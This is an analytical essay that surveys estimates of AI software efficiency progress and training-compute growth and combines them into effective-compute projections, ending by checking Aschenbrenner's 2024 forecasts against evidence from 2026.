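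A forecast of superintelligence should use the rate of frontier progress, because no existing model has the capabilities in question. Catch-up rates are more useful for estimating how soon smaller developers could reproduce a dangerous capability. The choice matters a great deal, because using Scher's median of 16× per year instead of 6× for three years would add 1.3 OOMs of effective compute to a projection.

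Frontier progress is harder to measure because a direct comparison would need much larger models built with older software, and nobody has built them. It could also be faster than catch-up progress. Scher notes that if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, matching a software improvement with compute alone could take an enormous amount of compute, which would make frontier progress very large on this measure.

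Of the estimates so far, the 6× from Ho and colleagues is the closest to what we need to forecast superintelligence, because it tracks the most capable models and excludes those known to be distilled. Their estimate is 9× for the models with the most efficient software, whether or not those models were the most capable. The most capable model of its time does not always have the most efficient software, and some developers make up for weaker software with more compute.

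The main estimates compare as follows:

| Source | Measure of capability | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss, 2012–2023 | Equation | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks | Equation, with k from model families | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks | Fixed capability | 10× (median) | 2–400× |
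| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizon | Equation | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Scher | Index of ten benchmarks | Fixed capability | 16× (median) to 57× | 2–30,000× |

The ranges for the two fixed-capability estimates show the spread between capability levels, while most of the other ranges are statistical intervals.

### Laboratories differ in software quality

The equation in *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that software quality depends only on the date, but a university and a leading AI company clearly don't have equally good software in the same year. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill shows that these differences can bias the estimate of software progress in either direction, because developers choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their software is.

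Suppose the companies with the best software also use the most data. Their models do better for both reasons, but the equation attributes the whole advantage to data and underestimates software progress. Suppose instead that a company with excellent software is already ahead and sees no need for a huge dataset. Its rivals use more data and get no better results, so data looks less useful than it is, and the equation overestimates software progress.

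Whitfill thinks either pattern is plausible, but he found a hint that the estimate is too high. In experiments that keep the software fixed, he puts the exponent on data, β, at around 0.37. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found about 0.04. The rate of progress in data efficiency is calculated by dividing by β, so if 0.04 is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too high. If β is instead 0.28, as in the formula given earlier, the rate is seven times too high.

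The factor of nine applies to the growth rate in OOMs. If it held for software progress as a whole, 2.8× a year (0.45 OOMs) would become 1.12× a year (0.05 OOMs). There is little evidence for such a large correction. Whitfill calls the factor a first-pass estimate and says the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The original study attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset.

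Whitfill also ran simulations using the study's real dates and dataset sizes, with a true rate of 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% when software quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed software quality varies, but they show that a moderate correlation can cause a large error.

Ho and colleagues later estimated k within model families, which avoids much of this problem because the software is the same throughout each family. But their result depends on a dozen Llama models. Whitfill prefers experiments that deliberately vary compute or software.

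### Distillation and training towards benchmarks

Because distillation can inflate the apparent software gain, Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis. Including them changed the central estimate only slightly, from about 6× to 5×, partly because it also let them use another model family to estimate k. This offers only limited reassurance, since some models in the main analysis may be distilled too. For example, Ho and colleagues suspect that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

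Scher deliberately kept distilled models in his data. He wants to measure catch-up progress, and followers do use existing models to train new ones, so the compute this saves is part of that progress. Including distilled models would be a mistake in a forecast of frontier progress.

Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress. Developers may train a model to do well on popular tests without improving it as much at other work, and test questions can end up in the training data. The index that Scher used includes tasks that require a model to use software tools. Few developers were training models for such tasks two years earlier, so older models may score badly on the index partly because they lack that training.

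Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers had trained models towards particular tests by comparing benchmarks on which major developers had reported results with benchmarks on which they had not. Models seemed 0.12 points more capable on the benchmarks with reported results. That is about two and a half months of progress at the usual rate of 0.55 points a year, and the difference was not statistically significant. But a published score is only a rough sign that a developer trained towards a test, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect.

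### Missing post-training compute

Most compute estimates in these datasets cover only pre-training, but the capability scores come from models that have also been through post-training. If a model uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and as much again for post-training, and it matches an older model that took 10²⁵ FLOP, counting only pre-training gives an apparent gain of 5× when the actual gain is 2.5×.

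Scher believes that post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models in his data. If so, the error would be small. He names Grok 4 as an exception. The problem will grow as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning.

An estimate based on loss, by contrast, is likely to be too low for today's models because it leaves out all improvements from post-training. Epoch AI put the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks. This was a one-off gain rather than a yearly rate, and part of it came from letting the models use more compute to answer each question.

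### Too few data points

The first method is especially sensitive to individual models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a 5× software gain in one month, which would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million×, over a year.

No one believes that software improved that fast. The two companies were working at the same time with different methods, and the month between the releases gives almost no indication of how long those methods took to develop. The calculated rate is absurdly high because it divides an ordinary difference between companies by a very short interval. If GPT-5 had come out a year after Grok 4, the same difference in compute would have given a rate of 5×.

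Averaging over a few models does not always solve the problem. When Scher added models with less certain compute estimates, including Grok 4, the line for one capability level had only three points and gave a rate of 2.65 × 10¹⁶ a year.

Errors in the compute estimates also tend to push the results upwards, because the method selects the model with the lowest estimated compute at each capability level. If ten equally good models each used 10²⁴ FLOP, but the estimates were off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the lowest estimate might be around 3 × 10²³. A later model whose compute was underestimated would look like a software improvement. Scher's early results reached 200× a year because a few models had incorrect compute figures, which he later corrected.

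One commenter on Scher's post argued that the results depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models that used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient software. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so widely, but agreed with Scher that catch-up progress was faster than 3× a year.

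Their predictions were also similar. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later, 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough to score 65, a twentyfold reduction. The commenter predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a reduction of about 13-fold.

### An overall judgement

In February 2026, Ho reviewed these estimates and their problems in Epoch AI's newsletter and put software progress at around 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This is his personal judgement, which he says might change from day to day. His estimate includes post-training, which is one reason it is higher than the familiar 3×. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists no newer overall estimate.

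Ho believes progress is rapid mainly because different approaches all allow for it. But these approaches are less independent than they look. The three studies from 2025 all draw on Epoch AI's compute data, and two of them rely on Llama 3.1 to estimate the effect of compute. A shared error could therefore affect several results at once.

Falling prices provide some outside evidence. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen 5× to 10× a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed about 3× a year to better algorithms. That figure measures efficiency in running models, which can improve at a different rate from efficiency in training them, so *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating it as confirmation of the 3× estimate for training.

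Ho's figure also does not separate catch-up from frontier progress, so 10× a year is not a direct measurement of the rate needed to forecast superintelligence. The interval, 2× to 50× a year, is more informative than the central value. Over three years, it compounds to a software gain of between 8× and 125,000×, while the interval for training compute, 4× to 6× a year, compounds to between 64× and 216×.

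## Finding out where software gains come from

Whether software progress could continue without more hardware depends on where the gains come from. If researchers keep finding methods that save compute at any scale, progress could continue on existing chips. If most of the gains come from a few methods that work better the more compute a developer uses, progress would slow once training compute stopped growing. Better data could also explain much of the improvement, and those gains might continue on fixed hardware for as long as developers can find or produce better data.

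The measured rates are hard to explain with the usual picture of a steady stream of clever algorithms. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. At Ho's central estimate of 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. In the same Epoch AI essay, Ho calls that implausible because the two designs have so much in common.

### Testing one improvement at a time

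In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for the missing factor by experiment. They trained a small, modern language model with 3.6 million parameters, then replaced one component at a time with an older version, a method called ablation. The extra compute the altered model needs to reach the same loss shows how much the newer component saves.

| Newer component | Compute gain |
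|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal values before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting the parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.7–1.9× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the 2017 version | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| A newer schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05× |

Even these small gains overlapped. Multiplying the efficiency losses from restoring four old components one at a time predicted a combined loss of 3.4×, but when the team restored all four at once, the fitted curves showed only 1.33×. Comparing individual training runs gave 2.7×, so the combined figure is uncertain. The team suspects that an old component does worse inside a modern design than it did among the parts it was built for. If so, multiplying the results of separate ablations exaggerates total progress.

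The team relied on other studies for the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and put it at about 2×. Ablations and published estimates together explained less than 100×, whereas the team had set out to explain the 22,000× gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* reported between 2012 and 2023.

### Gains that grow with compute

Next, the team compared two architectures, the LSTM and the Transformer, at several sizes. The LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer, which replaced it and underlies today's models, can access all earlier tokens directly.

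The Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. This gain is scale-dependent, meaning that it grows with training compute.

In the fitted curves, loss above a floor of 1.9 falls in proportion to compute to the power of −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's compute advantage at equal loss therefore grows in proportion to its compute to the power of 0.093 / 0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute makes this advantage about 2.4 times larger.

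The team extended these curves to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, its estimate of the frontier in 2025. That estimate comes from a broad trend across AI models, which lies well below the largest runs. It is 8.3 OOMs above 10¹⁵ FLOP, which increases the gain from 6.3× to about 10,000×. Doubling the gain for mixture-of-experts gives about 21,000×, close to the team's reported total of 21,400×.

Two changes account for 91% of this total, measured in orders of magnitude. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed 846×, and a correction known as Chinchilla rebalancing contributed nearly 10×. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on more parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. The earlier advice wasted almost no compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but wasted much more in larger runs.

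The team estimates a gain of 6,930× from 2012 to 2023, or 2.23× a year, with scale-dependent changes contributing 89% of the orders of magnitude. That is not far below the observational study's 2.8× a year, but it means something different. Someone who adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then only trained larger models would still show rapid software progress relative to an LSTM, but none relative to earlier Transformers.

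Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that efficiency would have grown 155× instead of 21,400× from 2017 to 2025 if every training run had used the same compute, 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

Nearly all of that 155× still comes from the switch to Transformers. Of the remaining gains, the team attributes 2× to mixture-of-experts and between 1.33× and 2.7× to the other components. Together, these amount to 13–23% a year over eight years, much lower than the rates in the previous section.

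### How far to trust the extrapolation

According to Epoch AI, the experiments covered 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷. The headline result therefore depends on extending the curves by at least five orders of magnitude. Even the 26× figure seems to depend partly on the fitted curve, because an LSTM that was 26× less efficient would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the Transformer, more than any LSTM run used.

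A small error in the slopes greatly changes the estimated total gain over that distance. In a sensitivity analysis, the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain by 2023 then ranged from 485× to 35,860×, around a central value of 3,360×, which is lower than the main estimate. The yearly rate is much less sensitive, ranging from about 1.8× to 2.6×.

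The LSTM baseline may also have been poorly tuned. Developers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the team found very little research on scaling LSTMs. Turning off a single technique, called dropout, reduced the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings at larger sizes might narrow the gap further. However, a study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol (2021) also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

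The team may have underestimated how much other gains depend on scale. It treats the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant 2×, but Forethought points to two later studies in which the gain grows with compute. Their estimates differ widely, with one at 7× for 10²² FLOP and the other at 20× for 10²⁰ FLOP.

### Better data as the main source

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters have credited algorithms with gains that came from better training data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on more data, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions similar to those in benchmarks.

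Millidge also cites AI laboratories' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data produced by human workers, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it from AI laboratories as far as he can tell. He admits that he has no detailed evidence, but he expects new data to help more than new designs. To test this, he proposes training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

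*pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a very similar experiment. The experiment uses one published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trains models on combinations of them with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. It compares the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since losses on different datasets are not comparable.

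At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data improved efficiency by 12.0× and the newest recipe by 3.7×, so data supplied about two thirds of the OOMs. Multiplying the two gives 44×, but changing both together improved efficiency by only about 15× over the six years (1.57× a year). As in the MIT ablations, the separate gains overlap.

This experiment is better evidence for the data explanation than Qwen3 because it varies data and design separately. But its models are tiny, and larger runs might show a smaller gain from data. A small model has little room for useless text, so it benefits greatly from careful filtering, while a large model can absorb more text of every kind. Filtering too strictly also makes a large model worse, because it then has to train on the same text many times.

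They might also show a larger gain from model design. Much of that work lets developers train on huge clusters without the run becoming unstable or running out of memory, and a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP barely tests it. The experiment also leaves out synthetic data and examples written by experts, both central to Millidge's argument.

Most of the leading models of 2023 to 2025 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, which is some evidence that their gains came from better data rather than scale. With an exponent of 0.39, tripling compute increases the Transformer's advantage by only about 1.5×, far too little to explain how much the models improved. Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation, although new post-training methods also contributed.

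If data is the main source of software gains, progress could continue even with fixed hardware. The essay reports a comment by AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could test many datasets by training models on each. This might speed up work on data considerably. But most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same collection of web pages, and better selection can bring only limited gains.

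### The falling cost of matching GPT-2

The cost of training a model to match GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 Google TPU v3 chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. By early 2026, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, for $73.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests that this total might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning the software to the hardware and 8× from better data. Only the total is measured, and he chose the parts to show that the total is compatible with his wider account. On his figures, software and data together improved 1.9× a year, and software alone improved 1.4× a year.

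*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster rate for a different measure. It reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year.

Both figures come from small runs. At 40% utilisation, three hours on eight H100s is about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the comparison misses any gain that appears only in larger models. It also rewards tuning that may not transfer. In a related contest to train a GPT-2-like model as quickly as possible, one entrant gained 9% by installing a newer version of PyTorch, a standard software library.

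Byrnes's wider account divides algorithmic progress into five kinds:

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | Architecture, optimiser | The Transformer, then probably under 10× since 2018 |
| Longer context | Forms of attention that need less memory | Important, but he gives no figure |
| Tuning to particular hardware | Faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20× over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
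| Data | Expert examples, synthetic data, distillation | Important, but he gives no figure for training |
| New capabilities | Training on human feedback, reasoning, images | Efficiency is the wrong measure |

The third kind is easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and its utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company might call this a software gain of 1.5×, but a forecaster who assumes constant utilisation has already included it in the growth of training compute.

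### What would happen on fixed hardware

E = A × T assumes that software efficiency can keep raising effective compute even if training compute never changes. An extreme version of scale-dependence replaces it with:

E = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute relative to a small reference run, and min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. A developer can benefit from better software only up to a limit set by the size of the run. Suppose T stays at 100 while A rises from 10 to 1,000:

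| Formula | E when A = 10 | E when A = 1,000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A × T | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100× |
| min(A, T) × T | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10× |

In the second case, growth stops when A reaches 100, and any further software improvement is useless until the developer has more compute.

Past trends alone may not show which formula is right. If A and T had both risen from 1 to 100, both formulas would give E = 10,000. Where compute is the limit, the second formula becomes E = T². A forecaster who assumed the first formula would credit half the OOMs to software progress, even if nobody had invented anything during that time.

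The MIT curves imply something milder, with a Transformer's effective compute relative to an LSTM growing roughly as T^1.39 and no hard limit. On fixed hardware, the gains from existing methods would stop growing, but new methods could still add to them.

Finding new methods may take much less compute than using them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. About half would have been possible even if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s.

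That count weights minor adjustments and major inventions equally, so the half that needed little compute might have supplied much less than half the gains. Among innovations that did use significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. Some discoveries need scale, as the Chinchilla correction shows. The error hardly mattered in small runs, so researchers had to compare many large ones to find it.

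One reply to the pessimistic view is that researchers looked for large-scale methods because compute was growing. They expected a much larger budget every year, so they reasonably pursued ideas that would help in the next run and dropped the rest. If budgets stopped growing, researchers could turn to saving compute at the existing scale, and they could find more than we would expect from the past record.

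The GPT-2 results give this reply some support, since people who aimed at a small, fixed target made steady progress. But universities and small companies have always had limited compute and good reason to look for such methods, and the ablations showed few large gains. Ho suspects that methods that help a lot at fixed compute are hard to find, because otherwise someone would have found them. He accepts, though, that very capable AI researchers might succeed.

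Forethought adds that a larger fixed stock of chips might leave more to discover, because different methods become worthwhile at each new level of compute. Researchers limited to runs of 10³² FLOP could have many options that don't exist at 10²⁷ FLOP. Past progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP would then be a poor guide to progress at either scale.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns pre-training, but much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning works poorly on small models because they solve too few of the training problems to learn from their successes. Its gains may therefore also depend on scale, but Forethought found no study that measures how they change with compute.

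## Combining the rates into a projection

Forecasters project effective compute by converting the growth rates of training compute and software efficiency to orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year and adding them. The projections here assume that research continues at about its recent pace, without a large speed-up from AI systems that do the research.

### How long five OOMs take

Five OOMs is a 100,000-fold increase. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, counts roughly that much effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which makes it a convenient unit for a large jump in capability. If training compute grows 5× a year and software efficiency 3×, the calculation is:

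log₁₀(5) + log₁₀(3) = 0.699 + 0.477 = 1.176 OOMs a year

5 / 1.176 = 4.25, or about 4.3 years

With Ho's central estimate of 10× for software, the total is 1.70 OOMs a year and the wait falls to 2.9 years. The table below keeps hardware at 5× and covers Ho's full interval.

| Software growth per year | Total OOMs per year | Years to gain five OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 3× | 1.18 | 4.3 |
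| 6× | 1.48 | 3.4 |
| 10× | 1.70 | 2.9 |
| 50× | 2.40 | 2.1 |

The hardware rate matters much less. If software improves 3× a year, raising hardware growth from 4× to 6× a year shortens the wait only from 4.6 to 4.0 years.

The two rates are unlikely to both be extreme in the same direction, so adding their low ends and their high ends would give too wide a range for the total. If the errors are independent and roughly normal in OOMs, their variances add. With central estimates of 5× and 10× a year, this gives an 80% interval of 1.0 to 2.4 OOMs a year, so five OOMs would take about two to five years. Nearly all of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the software rate.

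The growth rates themselves may be linked, however. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of research in which software progress depends on experiment compute, written here as X:

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

λ is how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and β is how much harder further gains become as the software improves. If X grows steadily, the growth of A settles at λ/β times the growth of X, both in OOMs. Suppose that training and experiment compute both grow 5× a year while software grows 3×, so that λ/β is 0.68. If compute growth then halved to 0.35 OOMs a year, software growth would eventually halve too, to 0.24, and five OOMs would take 8.5 years. A forecaster who left software at 3× would get 6.0 years. The equation has no term for the number of researchers, so it exaggerates the slowdown if extra staff can make up for missing experiments.

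For the near future, 5× may be slightly high. Epoch AI expects the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about 4× in 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple the 2025 figure. If training runs kept the same length and share of capacity, the compute they use would also grow about 4×.

### What forecasters have assumed

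Aschenbrenner's projection is the best known. He built it from two trends, growth in training compute and improvements in algorithms, each adding about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. He estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000 from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that algorithms added one to two OOMs. From GPT-4 to the end of 2027, he expected two more OOMs from compute, though he considered three plausible, and one to three from algorithms, with a best guess of two.

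Aschenbrenner uses prices to roughly check the algorithmic part, though he calls the calculation naive. GPT-4 cost about as much to use at launch as GPT-3 had, despite being far more capable. Developers who scale up efficiently put about half of the extra OOMs into parameters, and a model with more parameters costs more to run. Since the price did not rise, better algorithms may have supplied about half of the increase in effective compute.

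He projects a total of three to six OOMs for the period, with a best guess of about five. The two central figures add up to only four. He describes the period as four years, but there are 4.8 years between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027, which at one OOM a year comes to about five.

In May 2025, Eli Lifland, who works on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, estimated compute growth at 4.5× a year and software growth at 6.3×. Most of the evidence he collected pointed to about 4× for software, but he raised the rate by a third in orders of magnitude to allow for methods that help more at larger scale. He was very unsure of this adjustment. Lifland expected compute growth to slow to 1.55× a year between 2028 and 2031. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's total compute will fall to 1.25× a year by 2031.

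The AI Futures Project also published AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. Its hardware figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which projects that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25× a year and the leading company's share 1.5× a year, so that company's compute would grow 3.4× a year. The compute used in the scenario's training runs grows faster, at 5.1× a year, from 10²⁷ FLOP for a run ending in May 2025 to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for one ending in March 2027. Part of the difference comes from longer runs.

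Dean's forecast of the world's chip supply has held up well. He expected 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and chip makers had sold about 20 million. His projected training runs look too large, at least on the public record. He expected a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to finish in February 2026. That is eight times the estimate for Grok 4, which was still the largest known run in July 2026.

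*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the project's later model, a simulation in which growth in compute and research labour can change over time instead of following a fixed yearly rate. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon to set the effective compute AGI would require. In most runs, software accounts for more than half of the progress towards AGI. The input rates strongly affect the projected date. The same article reports that Davidson's older model gave a median of 2040 for AGI with his original settings, but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with the faster growth observed since.

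The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses growth rates of 5× a year for training compute and 2× to 6× a year for algorithmic efficiency. It gives two figures for the growth of training compute by 2030, 125-fold and about 3,000-fold, which correspond to three and about five years of growth at 5× a year. It also says that software progress at the top of its range could reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030, but four years at 6× a year would reduce it by a factor of about 1,300. It is safer to recalculate the totals from the yearly rates.

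| Forecast | Training compute per year | Software per year | Post-training gains | Total OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 (older forecast) | 3.2× | 3.2× | Separate, not in the total | 1.0 |
| Dean, April 2025 (older forecast) | 5.1× (projected for 2025–2027) | Hardware forecast only | – | – |
| Lifland, May 2025 (older forecast) | 4.5× | 6.3× | Partly included | 1.45 |
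| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, December 2025 | Changes over time | Calculated from research inputs | Included through the time horizon | Changes over time |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | 5× | 2–6× | Extra thinking time separate | 1.0–1.5 |
| Epoch AI's compute trend with Ho's software estimate, 2026 | 5× | 10× (2–50×) | Included | 1.7 (1.0–2.4) |

Forethought doesn't break down the growth of effective compute and puts the recent total at about 10× a year, or one OOM. The central estimates of total growth therefore range from 1.0 to 1.7 OOMs a year. Forecasters largely agree about hardware, and much of the remaining difference comes from whether they include post-training in the software rate.

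### Counting post-training gains once

Aschenbrenner did not include unhobbling (bringing out abilities a model already has) in his sum, although he thought it had contributed about as much as compute or algorithms. He expected it to turn chatbots into agents that could work like remote employees.

Newer estimates of software progress often already include gains from post-training. The familiar 3× a year covers only pre-training, but Ho's 10× includes post-training, as does the range of 16× to 60× in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. A forecaster can use 3× and add a separate amount for post-training, or use 10× alone.

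Suppose post-training is worth 0.5 OOMs a year. With hardware at 5× a year, the first approach gives 0.70 + 0.48 + 0.50 = 1.68 OOMs a year, nearly the same as the 1.70 from the second. Adding 0.5 to the second would count post-training improvements twice, raising the total to 2.2 OOMs a year and cutting the time to gain five OOMs from 2.9 years to 2.3.

A one-off gain is also easy to mistake for a yearly rate. Aschenbrenner cites a survey by Epoch AI in which techniques such as tool use and scaffolding (software that organizes a model's work on a long task) typically improved results on many benchmarks by the same amount as 5 to 30 times more compute. He also cites METR's tests of agents built on GPT-4, which solved 5% of tasks with the base model, 20% with the post-training it had at release and nearly 40% with later improvements. If four years of such work gave a total gain of 10×, it would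 add 0.25 OOMs a year. Counting that gain as a full OOM every year would give 10,000× over the same four years.

A projection that adds the gains from longer thinking separately may also count some of them twice. In 2024, Aschenbrenner judged that models could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. He estimated that millions of tokens would correspond to months of work, and that this increase of four OOMs in inference compute might be worth three OOMs of training compute. Reasoning models have since made part of that gain, so it already appears in their benchmark scores and in any software rate that forecasters calculate from those scores.

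### A cross-check with the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows a rough check on the total without separate rates for hardware and software. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. To convert points to OOMs, we need to know how many points a given increase in effective compute adds. The calculation below assumes 6.5 points for each natural-log unit, an increase of about 2.7×:

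6.5 × ln(10) ≈ 15 points per OOM

14 / 15 ≈ 0.93 OOMs a year

This calculation uses an assumed slope, and Epoch AI has not published the result as a measurement of effective compute. It also assumes that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, at the same slope for old and new models. Finally, it assumes that the entire gain comes from training, although some of reasoning models' scores come from longer thinking.

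At 0.93 OOMs a year, five OOMs would take a little over five years. If 0.70 of those 0.93 OOMs came from training compute, software would have improved only 1.7× a year, which is below the bottom of Ho's interval. But most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of under 0.2 OOMs a year, which would mean software improved at least 5.5× a year. The two periods only partly overlap, so this comparison is also rough.

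The assumed slope of 15 points per OOM may be too steep. Epoch AI reports that models without reasoning training have improved by 6 points a year. At the assumed slope, that is 0.4 OOMs a year, less than the 0.7 that 5× annual growth in training compute should have added by itself. Either those models' training compute grew much more slowly than 5× a year, or an OOM is worth fewer than 15 points.

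Ho and colleagues' scale, which comes from the same method as the ECI, gives a higher total. On that scale, capability rises by 0.55 points a year and tenfold more compute adds 0.39 points, so effective compute grows 1.4 OOMs a year. At that rate, five OOMs take about three and a half years. This figure depends on the same Llama models as the 6× estimate of software progress, so it doesn't independently support that estimate. The ECI is reasonably consistent with "roughly one OOM a year", but also with somewhat faster growth.

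### Scoring Aschenbrenner's projection

By late 2026, many of Aschenbrenner's intermediate predictions could be checked. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, near the middle of the range he cites, growth of 0.5 OOMs a year would have brought the largest run to 10²⁶ FLOP in August 2024. Epoch AI dates the first known model above that level, xAI's Grok 3, to February 2025. In July, xAI's Grok 4 moved ahead of the trend, with about 25 times GPT-4's compute compared with 15 times on the trend. By November 2026 the trend would have reached almost 70 times GPT-4's compute, or 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but no run of that size is publicly known. Developers now disclose so little that this may reflect secrecy rather than a slowdown.

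He predicted the size of computing clusters well. He expected the largest training cluster to reach about a million H100 equivalents and one gigawatt around 2026. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, now has 1.5 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI reports that the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt. These figures are for whole sites, and a training run may use only part of a site's capacity.

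For 2026 he also projected shipments of tens of millions of H100 equivalents and worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion. If cumulative sales grew 3.3× in 2025 to reach 20 million, about 14 million were sold that year. Growth of 2.5× would bring 2026 sales to about 35 million. At Dean's estimate of $20,000 per H100 equivalent, those would cost $700 billion, not counting buildings and power supply. Both projections therefore look right or somewhat low, although the cost figure is also a forecast from 2025.

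Revenue has been slower to arrive. Aschenbrenner suggested that a large technology company could reach $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, if revenue reached $10 billion in early 2025 and kept doubling every six months. Microsoft reported $13 billion in January 2025, so his starting point was about right. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts a frontier AI company's revenue at around $20 billion in late 2025, growing 4.1× a year. That growth rate is about the same as his, but revenue would reach only about $40 billion by mid-2026.

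Some of his predictions about capability came true early. He expected models to overtake experts on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, within a generation or two, and Bengio and colleagues report that leading models have done so. Models also learned to think for longer, much as he predicted. That was one of his three conditions for an AI coworker; the others were using a computer as a person does and learning a job as a new employee would. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues described progress on computer use but called reliability a bottleneck and long-term memory an emerging area of work.

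| Prediction | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
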